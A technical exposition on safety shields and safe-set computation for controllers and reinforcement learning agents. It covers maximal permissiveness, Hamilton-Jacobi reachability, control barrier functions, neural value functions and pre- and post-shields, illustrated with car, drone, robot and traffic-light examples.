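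This definition fixes a flaw in a 2017 definition, which required a shield to permit every run that never reaches an unsafe state. For example, a drone might fly east from 3A to 4A and then north to 4B in calm air without hitting anything. A shield that guarantees safety can't permit that flight, because it must allow or block the move to 4A before anyone knows whether the air will stay calm.

Minimal interference has two features that a designer may not want. It gives all interventions equal weight, although overruling a driver on a motorway may matter more than doing so in a car park. It also delays each intervention for as long as possible. A maximally permissive shield for the car would let the driver accelerate towards the cliff until only full braking could stop the car in time. To spare passengers this, the designer has to include gentle braking in the specification.

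### What justifies blocking a particular action

The argument so far assumes an adversary, but a learning agent usually faces a probabilistic environment, where a blocked action might be harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues respond that the shield's designer does not know the true Markov decision process (MDP), only an abstraction of it that lists what can happen but not how often. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which taking the action gives failure a positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards.

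Each state of the new MDP records the current state of the abstraction and the latest observation. After each action, all continuations that the abstraction permits are equally likely, so every finite run it permits has positive probability.

The shield blocks an action $a$ only if, after $a$, the adversary can force a violation using moves that the abstraction permits. Because the requirement is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps. In the new MDP, the environment makes those moves by chance with positive probability, however the agent responds. A shield that allowed $a$ would therefore fail to guarantee safety in an environment that the designer has no grounds to exclude.

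For the drone in 3A, this construction makes a gust and calm air equally likely at each step. If the drone flies east, it arrives in 4A with probability one half. From there, flying north leads to a collision with probability one half, and flying east always does. Flying east from 3A therefore leads to a collision with probability at least one quarter, whatever the drone does next.

The argument does not prove that the real wind behaves like this. If no wind ever blows in that street, flying east from 3A is harmless, but the shield still blocks it. Alshiekh and colleagues claim only that their shield interferes least among shields that must work in *every* MDP that fits the abstraction. To make the shield allow a blocked action again, a designer has to show that some outcome cannot occur and remove it from the abstraction.

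### Zero risk and the worst case

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, knowing all the probabilities exactly would not help a designer who demands that failure have probability zero.

To compare the two settings, we turn the MDP into a game by dropping its probabilities. Like Brorholt and colleagues, we keep exactly the transitions with positive probability. Let $W$ be the safe set of this game. From a state in $W$, a controller that stays in $W$ avoids failure on every run that can occur, so the probability of failure is zero.

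From a state outside $W$, no policy can achieve this. Let $k$ be the state's rank and let $p$ be the smallest positive probability in the MDP. Each move by the controller lowers the rank. Each time chance decides, at least one outcome lowers the rank, and that outcome has a probability of at least $p$. Failure within $k$ moves therefore has a probability of at least

$$p^k > 0,$$

whatever the policy. If $p$ is one in a hundred and $k$ is 3, the bound is one in a million. That is very small, but a demand for zero risk excludes it just as firmly as a risk of one half.

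The safe set depends only on which outcomes are possible, as Cano Córdoba also notes about these games. Probabilities become useful once the designer accepts some risk, but then a maximally permissive shield may not exist, because two actions can each keep the risk within the limit while mixing them freely exceeds it.

The equivalence can fail for continuous quantities. Suppose the wind speed is spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second, and the drone crashes only at exactly 10. The probability of a crash is zero, but an adversary could cause one by choosing that speed.

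It also does not hold for goals other than avoiding failure, even in a finite MDP. For example, a drone that can take off only in calm air, with an even chance of calm each minute, will eventually take off with probability 1. But an adversary could keep the wind blowing for ever, so it never takes off.

### Goals that must eventually be reached

Maximal permissiveness has a similar limit. Suppose a drone must eventually deliver a parcel and is hovering above the landing pad in calm air. At each step it can land or hover, and if it hovers it can still land later. A rule that permits every action after which delivery is still possible therefore lets the drone hover at every step and never deliver the parcel.

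A strategy that permits ten steps of hovering and then requires landing guarantees delivery, but one that permits a thousand steps also guarantees it and permits more. We can always raise the limit without losing the guarantee, so no winning strategy permits everything that the others permit.

Cano Córdoba gives the corresponding example for shields. An agent can choose $a$ or $b$ at each step, and the specification requires at least one $a$. A correct shield must at some step $k$ overrule an agent that always chooses $b$. But it then also overrules an agent that chooses $b$ through step $k$ and $a$ afterwards, which would have met the specification unaided. The same is true for every $k$, so no minimally correct shield exists.

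Bernet and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the requirement goes beyond safety. They work with *parity games*, in which each state has a number and the controller wins an infinite run if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. These games can encode any requirement that a finite automaton can express. Suppose the controller loses an infinite run in such a game although it could still have won from every state along the run, as with endless hovering. For each $n$, the controller has a winning strategy that follows this run for $n$ moves and then switches to one that wins from there. A largest winning strategy would therefore permit the first $n$ moves of the run for every $n$. Since a strategy permits moves one at a time, it would then permit the whole run, which the controller loses.

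A largest winning strategy can therefore exist only if the game has no such run. In that case, staying among the winning states is enough to win, so the game is effectively a safety game.

One of their examples shows why the union of winning strategies was safe earlier but is not safe in general. In a version retold with a robot, there are two rooms and a wet floor that the robot may cross only finitely often. From the left room, the robot can enter the right room directly or across the wet floor. From the right room, it can go back or stay. One winning strategy never uses the wet floor and permits everything else. Another permits the wet floor but never lets the robot return to the left room, so the robot crosses at most once. A controller that may follow either strategy at each step can cross the wet floor, return, and cross again infinitely often.

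A designer who needs both progress and a permissive shield can impose a deadline, which turns the goal into a safety property with its own largest strategy. A later deadline permits more, so the designer has to decide how much delay is acceptable. Bernet and colleagues propose a less arbitrary standard, a strategy that permits every play permitted by some *memoryless* winning strategy, and they prove that one always exists. The strategy uses counters to limit visits to the states that count against the controller. For the robot, this gives a limit of one crossing. A limit of five would also win and permit more, but no memoryless winning strategy allows a second crossing. The counters turn the problem back into a safety game, although that game may be exponentially larger than the original.

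### The premises

The guarantee that a controller can stay in $W$, and that $W$ is as large as possible, depends on the following assumptions:

- The game has finitely many states. In an infinite game the rounds may never finish the job. Suppose the controller must name a whole number $n$, after which the system fails in $n$ steps. Every choice ends in failure, but no round removes the state in which the controller chooses, because some of its options always survive that round.
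- Whichever player has the turn always has at least one move.
- The players move one after the other, and the controller knows the exact current state, including the state of any automaton that tracks the rules.
- The requirement is a safety property, and the game represents every violation of it as an unsafe state.
- Play starts in $W$, and the controller takes only allowed actions from its first move onward.
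- The model includes everything the environment can do and no action that the controller cannot carry out. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded system can violate its specification only after the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes.

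## How is the safe set computed for continuous motion?

The backward search for finite games removes states one by one, so it needs a list of them. A moving car's states can't be listed, because its position and speed vary continuously. In simple cases, we can still work out the boundary of the safe set by hand.

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall and approaches it at speed $v$. Its brakes can slow it by up to $b$ metres per second every second. The adversary can push the car toward or away from the wall with an acceleration of up to $w$, which is smaller than $b$. If the driver brakes fully while the adversary pushes toward the wall, the car slows at the rate $b-w$. Its state is safe exactly when it has room to stop:

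$$d > \frac{v^2}{2(b-w)}.$$

If the inequality holds, full braking stops the car before the wall even against the strongest push, and a weaker push only shortens the stopping distance. The brakes can then hold the car still, since $b$ exceeds $w$. If the inequality fails, the adversary can push toward the wall at full strength, and no driver can stop in time. With $v = 20$ m/s, $b = 8$ m/s² and $w = 2$ m/s², the limit is $400/12 = 33.3$ metres. Without the push it would be 25 metres, so a shield that ignored the push would wrongly treat a car 30 metres from the wall as safe.

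A shield that runs on a computer makes its decisions at intervals, for example every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the driver wants to accelerate at $a$ for the next $\tau$ seconds. In the worst case the push adds $w$, so the car covers $s = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+w)\tau^2$ metres and ends the step at speed $v + (a+w)\tau$. The shield can allow the step if the car will still have room to stop afterwards:

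$$d - s > \frac{(v+(a+w)\tau)^2}{2(b-w)}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d > \frac{v^2}{2(b-w)} + \frac{a+b}{b-w}\,s.$$

For an acceleration of 3 m/s² and a step of 0.1 seconds, $s$ is 2.025 metres and the last term is 3.7 metres. The driver may therefore accelerate for one more step only if the wall is more than 37.0 metres away. Between 33.3 and 37.0 metres, the car is in a safe state, but the shield forbids this acceleration. For full braking, $a = -b$ and the last term is zero, so the shield allows full braking in every safe state.

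### From finite games to regions of space

The calculation was easy because the best action and the worst push were obvious and never changed. That isn't true of two aircraft that can each turn left or right. Control engineers developed a general method around 1970. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) studied how to keep a system inside a "target tube", a permitted region for each time step. They treated nature as an adversary and worked backward from the last step. From each region, they removed the states from which no control can guarantee that the system enters what remains of the next region.

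A year later, Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, asked when a controller can keep a system in a region $X$ for ever. He used the operator

$$R(X) = X \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X),$$

where the controller commits to its input before the disturbance acts. He proved that the controller can hold the system in $X$ from every starting point in $X$ if and only if $R(X) = X$. If the equation fails, the starting points from which it can stay in $X$ for ever form the largest subset of $X$ that does satisfy it. This is the same greatest fixpoint as in a finite game.

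In continuous space, however, the rounds may never end, and the set that remains in the limit may still contain dangerous states, as in the game where the controller names the number of steps until failure. Bertsekas constructed another example of this problem and found conditions that rule it out. In ordinary space, the problem cannot occur if the permitted region and the set of controls are closed and bounded, and the next state is a continuous function of the present state and the control, plus a disturbance. The number-naming game does not meet these conditions because the controller's set of choices is unbounded.

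### A value for every state

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the value function, which gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let $l(x)$ be the margin function, here the distance to the wall, and let $V(x,T)$ be the smallest margin that occurs during the next $T$ seconds if the controller does its best and the adversary its worst. The system moves at the rate $f(x,u,e)$, where the controller picks $u$ and the adversary picks $e$. For a very short time $\delta$,

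$$V(x,T+\delta) \approx \min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_u \min_e V\big(x + \delta f(x,u,e),\,T\big)\Big\},$$

because the smallest margin occurs either now or later. The right-hand side is non-negative if $x$ is not unsafe and the controller can move to a state whose value is non-negative for the remaining time. Each short step is therefore a round of the backward search.

As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes the equation

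$$\min\Big\{\,l(x) - V,\ -\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} + \max_u \min_e \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,e)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = l(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ measures how $V$ changes with each coordinate of the state, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. $V$ can have kinks where no gradient exists, so mathematicians use a generalised kind of solution called the *viscosity solution*. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proves for an equivalent equation that this solution identifies exactly the states from which the adversary can force failure within the time $T$.

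For many systems, $V(x,T)$ converges to a limit $V(x)$ as $T$ grows. The safe set is then the set of states where $V(x) \geq 0$. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that this set contains every controlled-invariant subset of the permitted region.

For the car, the limit is the distance that remains after an emergency stop,

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2(b-w)}.$$

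We can check this against the equation. The distance changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed at the rate $u+e$, so the value changes at the rate

$$-v - \frac{v}{b-w}(u+e).$$

The controller maximises this by braking fully, $u = -b$, and the adversary minimises it by pushing toward the wall, $e = w$. The result is $-v + v = 0$, as the equation requires of a value that no longer depends on $T$. (The condition $V \geq 0$ counts a car that stops exactly at the wall as safe. If touching the wall is a failure, the condition is $V > 0$.)

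Stopping the computation too early gives a set that is too large. At 20 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, a car that brakes fully covers at most 17 metres in the next second, so $V$ for a horizon of one second is 3. As the horizon grows, $V$ falls to $-13.3$, because the car hits the wall after the first second. At this speed, a horizon of 3.3 seconds is long enough, since the car has stopped by then.

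Taking the minimum with $l(x)$ counts entering the unsafe states at any time as a failure. A calculation that looked only at the end of the horizon would miss a failure if the controller drove through the unsafe states and out the other side. In their proof, Mitchell and colleagues prevent this by allowing the adversary to freeze the motion at any moment. They also cautiously assume that the adversary sees the controller's present input, but not its future inputs, before reacting.

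One test of the method used two aircraft that fly at fixed speeds and can turn. One tries to come within a given distance of the other, which tries to escape. Only their relative position and heading matter, so the state has three coordinates. When the aircraft are identical, the problem has an exact solution. The computed boundary was compared with about 240,000 points from that solution, and it differed by less than 3 per cent of a grid cell on average and by about one cell at most. Another test used flight data from the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California, and counted losing five nautical miles of separation as failure. In approximately 1,600 cases, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

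The safe set depends on what the model allows the adversary to do. In a hardware test in *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter came from a model in which the drone kept a constant heading and speed, and the two collided when the drone turned into the robot's path. Letting the drone turn in the model, as the pursuing aircraft can, would have covered this case but made the safe set smaller.

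### What a grid costs

A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of states. With 100 points along each axis and eight bytes per value, three coordinates take a million points and 8 megabytes, while six take $10^{12}$ points and 8 terabytes. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three coordinates, while four or five were slow but feasible. Faster computers help only a little, because each additional coordinate multiplies the work by 100. Even the simplified car on a race track in Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, has five coordinates, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate.

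Some systems split into smaller parts. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a technique that computes a set for each part separately and then recovers the exact set for the whole system, even if the parts share some coordinates and inputs. It has been applied to six- and ten-coordinate models of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. If a system does not split exactly, one can treat a coordinate from another part as a disturbance. This gives the adversary more freedom than it has in reality, so the computed safe set may be too small.

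A robot can also plan with a simple model and treat the complicated dynamics of its legs as part of the disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot. In tests before the hardware trials, under the strongest disturbance of 0.4 m/s, the planner reached its goal in 99 per cent of cases but did so safely in only 81 per cent. On hardware, the robot got past the obstacles without collisions under two different walking controllers. The theoretical guarantee holds only if every difference between the robot and the simple model stays within the assumed disturbance bound and the numerical errors are small.

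Ordinary solvers are designed for accuracy rather than caution. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the numerical error can have either sign, so a grid may classify a dangerous state near the boundary as safe. A shield that relies on the grid needs a margin to cover this error.

### Why a safe subset may be useless

If computing the exact safe set takes too much computation, a designer can look for a simpler set inside it, but a shield can rely on that subset only if it is itself controlled-invariant. For example, the states in which the car is at least 40 metres from the wall and travels at no more than 20 m/s are all safe, because the car needs at most 33.3 metres to stop. But a car exactly 40 metres away that approaches at 20 m/s leaves this set at once, even if it brakes fully. A shield that allows only actions that keep the car in the set would have to forbid every action in that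 state.

Moving the box further from the wall doesn't help, since a car at its edge still needs room to stop. The usable part of the box contains only the states that satisfy

$$d - 40 \geq \frac{v^2}{2(b-w)},$$

as if the wall stood 40 metres closer.

One remedy is to start from a small set that is known to be controlled-invariant and add the states from which the controller can reach it without failing on the way. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) uses this construction to obtain a controlled-invariant set from a finite-horizon computation. For our car, the starting set can be the parked states in front of the wall. A two-second horizon adds the safe states with speeds up to 12 m/s, because full braking slows the car by at least 6 m/s every second. The controller can always keep the car in the enlarged set by braking.

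### Cells and enclosing shapes

Another approach is to divide the continuous states into finitely many cells and solve a finite game on the cells. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists this discretisation among the ways to build shields for continuous systems. For each cell and action, the game must include a transition to every cell that the system could enter from any point in the original cell under any disturbance. The game therefore allows some sequences of transitions that the real system cannot follow. This gives the adversary extra power, so the computed safe set is sound but may leave out some safe states.

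The computed safe set may be much too small. Suppose the speed cells are 1 m/s wide, with a separate cell for standstill, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Against the worst push, full braking removes only 0.6 m/s per step. A car at 20.9 m/s slows to 20.3 and is still in the cell from 20 to 21. The finite model records only the car's cell, so the adversary can treat the car as travelling at 20.9 again. In the model, the car never leaves its speed cell, and the search keeps only parked cars in the safe set.

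With speed cells 0.1 m/s wide, the car drops at least six cells per step, which matches its true rate of slowing. If the distance cells are 0.1 metres long, rounding still adds an error of up to 0.1 metres per step. An emergency stop from 20 m/s takes about 34 steps, so the computed limit exceeds the true 33.3 metres by less than 4 metres. A map that covers 100 metres and 30 m/s then has about 300,000 cells. Using cells makes the problem finite, but their number still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The computation must also check the path within each step, because a drone at 20 m/s moves two metres in 0.1 seconds and could pass through a thin wall between two samples.

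A shield can avoid using a grid by enclosing all the states that may follow an action in a simple shape, such as a box or polyhedron, and checking that the shape contains no unsafe state. To guarantee safety beyond the end of the calculation, it can also check that the shape ends up inside a known controlled-invariant set. For example, a car that starts 40 metres from a wall at 20 m/s and brakes fully for one second will be 23 to 25 metres from the wall, at 10 to 14 m/s. The worst corner of this box is 23 metres and 14 m/s, from which the car needs 16.3 metres to stop, so the whole box is safe. Using a box doesn't make the shield reject any safe actions here, because the same push produces both the shortest distance and the highest speed. In other systems, the worst corner may be impossible, and the shield will then reject some safe actions.

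One can also fix the shape of the safe set in advance, for example as an ellipsoid. For linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control and the disturbance, Bertsekas gave a condition under which an ellipsoid is controlled-invariant and a simple feedback rule that keeps the system inside it. In ten dimensions, an ellipsoid centred at the origin requires 55 numbers, whereas a grid with 100 points per axis requires $10^{20}$. The method works only if the controls are strong enough and some linear feedback can stabilise the system. The ellipsoid may also leave out many safe states, since the true boundary can have any shape.

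### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* $h$ describes a candidate set as the states with $h(x) \geq 0$. To show that the controller can stay in the set, we need to examine only its boundary. Wang and colleagues derive the condition for systems without disturbances from a theorem by Nagumo. At every boundary point, some control must keep $h$ from decreasing. With an adversary, one control must do this against every disturbance:

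$$\exists u\ \forall e:\ \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u,e) \geq 0 \quad\text{whenever } h(x) = 0.$$

The function must be smooth, with a non-zero gradient on the boundary, and the candidate set must contain no unsafe state.

A *control barrier function* also limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. A common requirement is that $h$ never decrease faster than $\kappa h$, for a positive constant $\kappa$ that the designer chooses, so the permitted rate of decrease falls to zero as the system nears the boundary. At each moment, a filter selects the control closest to the agent's request among those that meet this requirement.

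The car's value function can serve as $h$. For a moving car, the requirement becomes

$$u \leq -b + \kappa\,\frac{b-w}{v}\,h.$$

At 20 m/s with $\kappa = 1$ per second, the filter does not restrict an ordinary car 100 metres from the wall. At 60 metres it forbids any acceleration, at 40 metres it requires braking at 6 m/s², and at the boundary it requires the full 8 m/s². The maximally permissive shield would let the driver keep accelerating until 37 metres. Wang and colleagues note that filters that switch to an emergency control only at the boundary can make a system chatter when the agent repeatedly drives it there, while barrier filters correct it smoothly. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

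*From Space to Time* (2025) describes finding a valid $h$ as an unsolved challenge. The natural candidate, $h = d$, fails because a car still moving when it reaches the wall will reduce $d$ whatever the driver does. The candidate $h = d - v^2/2b$ also fails because it accounts for braking but ignores the push. When $h = 0$ and the car is moving at 20 m/s, the worst push makes $h$ fall at $vw/b = 5$ metres per second even under full braking.

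*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a hardware test of this kind of mistake. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to cross a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, on a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered with slippery plates. The robot consistently slid out of the permitted region without a filter, and it also failed consistently with a filter that assumed no disturbance. A third controller, which used data from 5,000 steps on the course to account for the slipping, succeeded in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate its failure rate, and its guarantee is probabilistic rather than worst-case. But the comparison suggests that the second controller failed because it ignored the disturbance, rather than because of the barrier method itself.

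### Neural value functions

For systems with many coordinates, a neural network can store an approximation $\hat V$ of the value function without a grid. DeepReach, the method that *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as closely as possible. *ConDR* (2026) notes that the network equals the true value function only in the limit where the error in the equation vanishes everywhere. A network with a small average error can still assign a positive value to a dangerous state, so its output needs verification.

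If the difference between $\hat V$ and $V$ is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, then

$$\{x : \hat V(x) \geq \varepsilon\} \subseteq \{x : V(x) \geq 0\}.$$

For the car, an error bound of one metre would mean staying up to two metres farther from the wall than necessary. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) formally bounds the error over the whole region of interest and so obtains sound inner and outer approximations. The inner approximation contains only safe states, but it need not be controlled-invariant. Small ripples in $\hat V$ can give it an edge that the system cannot avoid crossing, like the edge of the 40-metre box.

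*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) searches for states where a trained network violates invariance and uses them for further training. It reports larger certified regions and shorter certification times on all its benchmarks. *ConDR* instead changes the training target so that the predicted set of lost states contains the true one. This biases errors towards labelling safe states as lost, but a network that only approximates its target still needs checking.

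When only a simulator is available, two policies can learn by playing against each other. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* describes a control policy that maximises a learned estimate of the safety value and a disturbance policy that minimises it. This method scales to systems too large to solve on a grid, but the learned adversary may not find the worst disturbance, so winning against it does not prove that a state is safe.

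*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests three filters on a simulated Go2 robot, modeled with 36 coordinates, that has to jump across a gap. A learned adversary could push any part of the torso with up to 30 newtons, and each filter was tested in 1,000 simulated episodes. The first filter only avoided failure, and the robot rarely completed the jump. The second required the robot to reach the far side safely, and the robot often got there but could fall while landing or steadying itself. The third also required the robot to remain safe after landing, and it succeeded significantly more often than the other two. The second filter's target was not controlled-invariant because it included states from which the robot could not stay upright.

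## How does a shield keep a learning or planning agent inside the safe set?

The first shields protected computer circuits rather than learning agents. Engineers often cannot prove that a complex circuit always obeys its most important rules. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit, the shield, to the original circuit's outputs. The shield reads the original circuit's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when a critical rule requires it. The method builds the shield from the rules alone, so it works even if the original design is too complex to analyse or its supplier keeps it secret.

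Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Let $h$ and $f$ be true when the highway and the farm road have green, and let $p$ be true when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield for these two rules outputs

$$h' = \neg p \wedge h, \qquad f' = \neg p \wedge \neg h \wedge f.$$

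If the design gives both roads a green light, the shield turns the farm road's light red. It leaves the design's outputs unchanged when they obey both rules.

A third rule requires both roads to be red for a moment before green moves from one to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty design switches green directly to the highway. The shield can show red on both roads for one step. If the design still gives the highway green in the next step, that output is now legal and the shield lets it through. The shield could also keep the farm road green, but then the same output would break the rule again and need a second correction.

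To keep corrections short, Bloem and colleagues require a shield to be *k-stabilizing*. After a violation, it may deviate from the design for at most $k$ consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. They count a violation as soon as the design's output would take the system out of the safe set, because correcting outputs may no longer help once the system has left it. A counter turns this limit into a safety property. It is set to $k$ at each violation and falls by one per step, and changing an output after it reaches zero counts as a failure. The usual backward search then either finds a shield or shows that $k$ is too small. For the traffic light, $k = 1$ is enough.

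For some rules, no finite $k$ works. Suppose a machine must stay in mode A forever or in mode B forever, and the design's first output selects neither. Whichever mode the shield chooses, the design may select the other from then on, so a single violation can force the shield to overrule the design at every later step.

The bound also relies on violations being rare. If a second violation occurs during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to preserve the design's outputs. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) reports that Wu and colleagues criticised this weakness against bursts of errors and proposed a shield that minimises the deviation separately at each step.

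### One time step with a pre-shield

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes often, because it has to try actions to discover which are bad. When Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, they dropped the bound $k$ and added a model of the environment. Their shield evaluates each action from the current state. After a correction, the agent sees the resulting state and can choose its next action accordingly, but a circuit may continue as if its original output had taken effect. In one test by Bloem and colleagues, the shield blocked a data transfer that a bus controller had started too early, and the controller then waited for the blocked transfer to finish.

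A *pre-shield* acts before the agent chooses. Let $g$ be the shield's internal state, which combines the state of the automaton for the rules with the state of the environment model. Let $\ell$ be the latest observation. One time step then works as follows:

1. The shield reads $\ell$ and gives the agent the list
$$\mathrm{Allowed}(g,\ell) = \{a : \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W\}.$$
2. The agent picks an action $a$ from the list.
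3. The environment carries out $a$, moves to a new state and returns a reward.
4. The shield updates its internal state to $\delta(g,\ell,a)$.

The formula has no separate term for the adversary because the adversary's move is the next observation, and $W$ already accounts for every observation possible under the model.

The agent must be able to use such a list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions that two common learning algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization and deep Q-learning, have *masked* versions, which take the forbidden actions as an extra input. Suppose a drone's policy chooses north with probability 0.5, east with 0.3 and south with 0.2, and the shield forbids east. Masking sets the probability of east to zero and rescales north and south to about 0.71 and 0.29.

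Q-learning instead keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it moves the estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum should include only the actions that the shield allows in $s'$. Otherwise it may select a forbidden action whose initial estimate is too high. The agent can never try that action, so nothing would correct the estimate, and the error would spread to earlier states.

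### One time step with a post-shield

A *post-shield* acts after the agent has chosen. If the agent proposes $a$, the shield sends the environment the action

$$\lambda(g,\ell,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W,\\ a' & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is a fixed action with $\delta(g,\ell,a') \in W$. The shield then updates its internal state with the action that the environment carried out, which may differ from the proposal.

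This design doesn't need a masked learning algorithm. It even works for a trained agent with a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the shield chooses the replacement action, and an arbitrary safe action may be a poor one. For example, if the agent chooses to fly north-east around a building, north is probably a better replacement than south-west.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The post-shield carries out the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if they are all unsafe. If the agent ranks every available action, it ends up taking its highest-ranked safe action, just as it would with a pre-shield.

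### Which action gets the reward?

When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent must decide which action to credit with the reward. Suppose a robot at a ledge proposes "forward", the shield replaces this with "left", and the robot receives a reward of 5. If the robot doesn't know about the replacement and credits the 5 to "forward", it learns nothing about "left". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to "left".

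That leaves open what to do with the estimate for "forward". If the robot doesn't update it, the estimate stays at its initial value. Suppose that value is zero, and the safe actions at the ledge all have negative estimates because they use energy. The robot will then propose "forward" every time, because it has the highest estimate.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to update the agent's estimate for "forward" after the shield overrides it. The agent can give "forward" a penalty, such as $-10$, which teaches it to propose something else. Or it can credit "forward" with the reward of 5 that it received for moving left. This works because *proposing* "forward" at the ledge does lead to a reward of 5, as long as the shield replaces it with "left". The estimate is false only as a prediction of what would happen if the robot moved forward.

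Both methods let the agent learn about several actions in one step. If the agent submits three actions and all are unsafe, it can update four estimates, one for each submitted action and one for the replacement.

### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process (MDP). Alshiekh and colleagues argue that these proofs still hold when a shield removes or replaces actions, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP.

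Its states are pairs $(s,g)$ of an environment state and a shield state. Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and let $\ell = f(s)$ be what the shield observes in $s$. With a pre-shield, the agent picks an allowed action $a$, and the pair moves to

$$\big(s',\ \delta(g,f(s),a)\big) \quad\text{with probability } P(s' \mid s,a).$$

With a post-shield, the agent may propose any action, and the same formula applies with $\lambda(g,f(s),a)$ in place of $a$. In both cases, the probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and the agent's choice, so the process is an MDP. An algorithm that converges in every finite MDP therefore converges in this one.

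The shielded agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits. If a drone's shortest route leads through a dangerous cell, the drone will learn the best of the remaining routes. Algorithms that have no convergence guarantee without a shield, including many based on neural networks, don't gain one by adding it. Safety doesn't depend on convergence, however, because the shield keeps play in $W$ whatever the agent has learned.

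The argument first requires that the shield not change over time. Suppose a shield replaces "forward" with "left" for the first thousand episodes and with "right" afterwards. The same proposal in the same state then has different consequences at different times, so no single MDP describes them. The shield may choose replacements at random, but the probabilities must stay fixed for each state and proposal. Shields that change as data arrive don't meet this condition while they are changing.

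The learner must also see the shield's internal state. Suppose the water tank's controller sees only that the level is 50 litres and proposes closing an open valve. A post-shield allows this only if the valve has been open for at least three seconds, so the same proposal at the same level can have different results for reasons the learner can't observe. A pre-shield's list of allowed actions doesn't solve this problem, because it contains only "open" both one second and two seconds after the valve opens, even though the controller must wait longer in the first case before it can choose again.

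The learner does not need to observe the shield's state if the environment's state already determines it. For example, if a drone only has to avoid buildings, its current cell determines which actions are safe. If the shield has a memory that the learner cannot observe, the shield still keeps the system safe, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

### Why the shield stays on after training

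An agent trained behind a post-shield may still need the shield after training, because its final policy may propose unsafe actions. If the agent credits an unsafe proposal with the reward for the action that replaced it, it has no reason to avoid that proposal. Penalties discourage unsafe proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that they do not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. For example, the agent may never have visited some of the states where it would propose one.

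A pre-shield has the same problem, since an agent that could never choose an action has not learned why it should avoid it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to collect its own apples first or to make the other crash. The shield blocked turns with too high a risk of a collision. In two of the four training conditions, the agent also received a penalty of 100 points for each blocked turn. The agents then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without one:

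| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When the four agents played without a shield, the one that had trained without a shield won the most games, but with a shield all four won about equally often. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties did not fully teach the agents to avoid collisions because a blocked turn may come well before the crash it could cause, which makes the link hard to learn. The table covers only one map and one set of rewards, but it supports keeping the shield on, since even the agent that had trained without a shield won more games with one.

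### Computing the shield during operation

So far, the designer has computed $W$ before the agent starts. In a large environment this may take too long, and most of the computation covers states the agent will never visit. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the shield while the agent is moving. Their method relies on many agents making decisions only at certain points. For example, a robot in a corridor doesn't need to decide where to turn until it reaches the next crossing.

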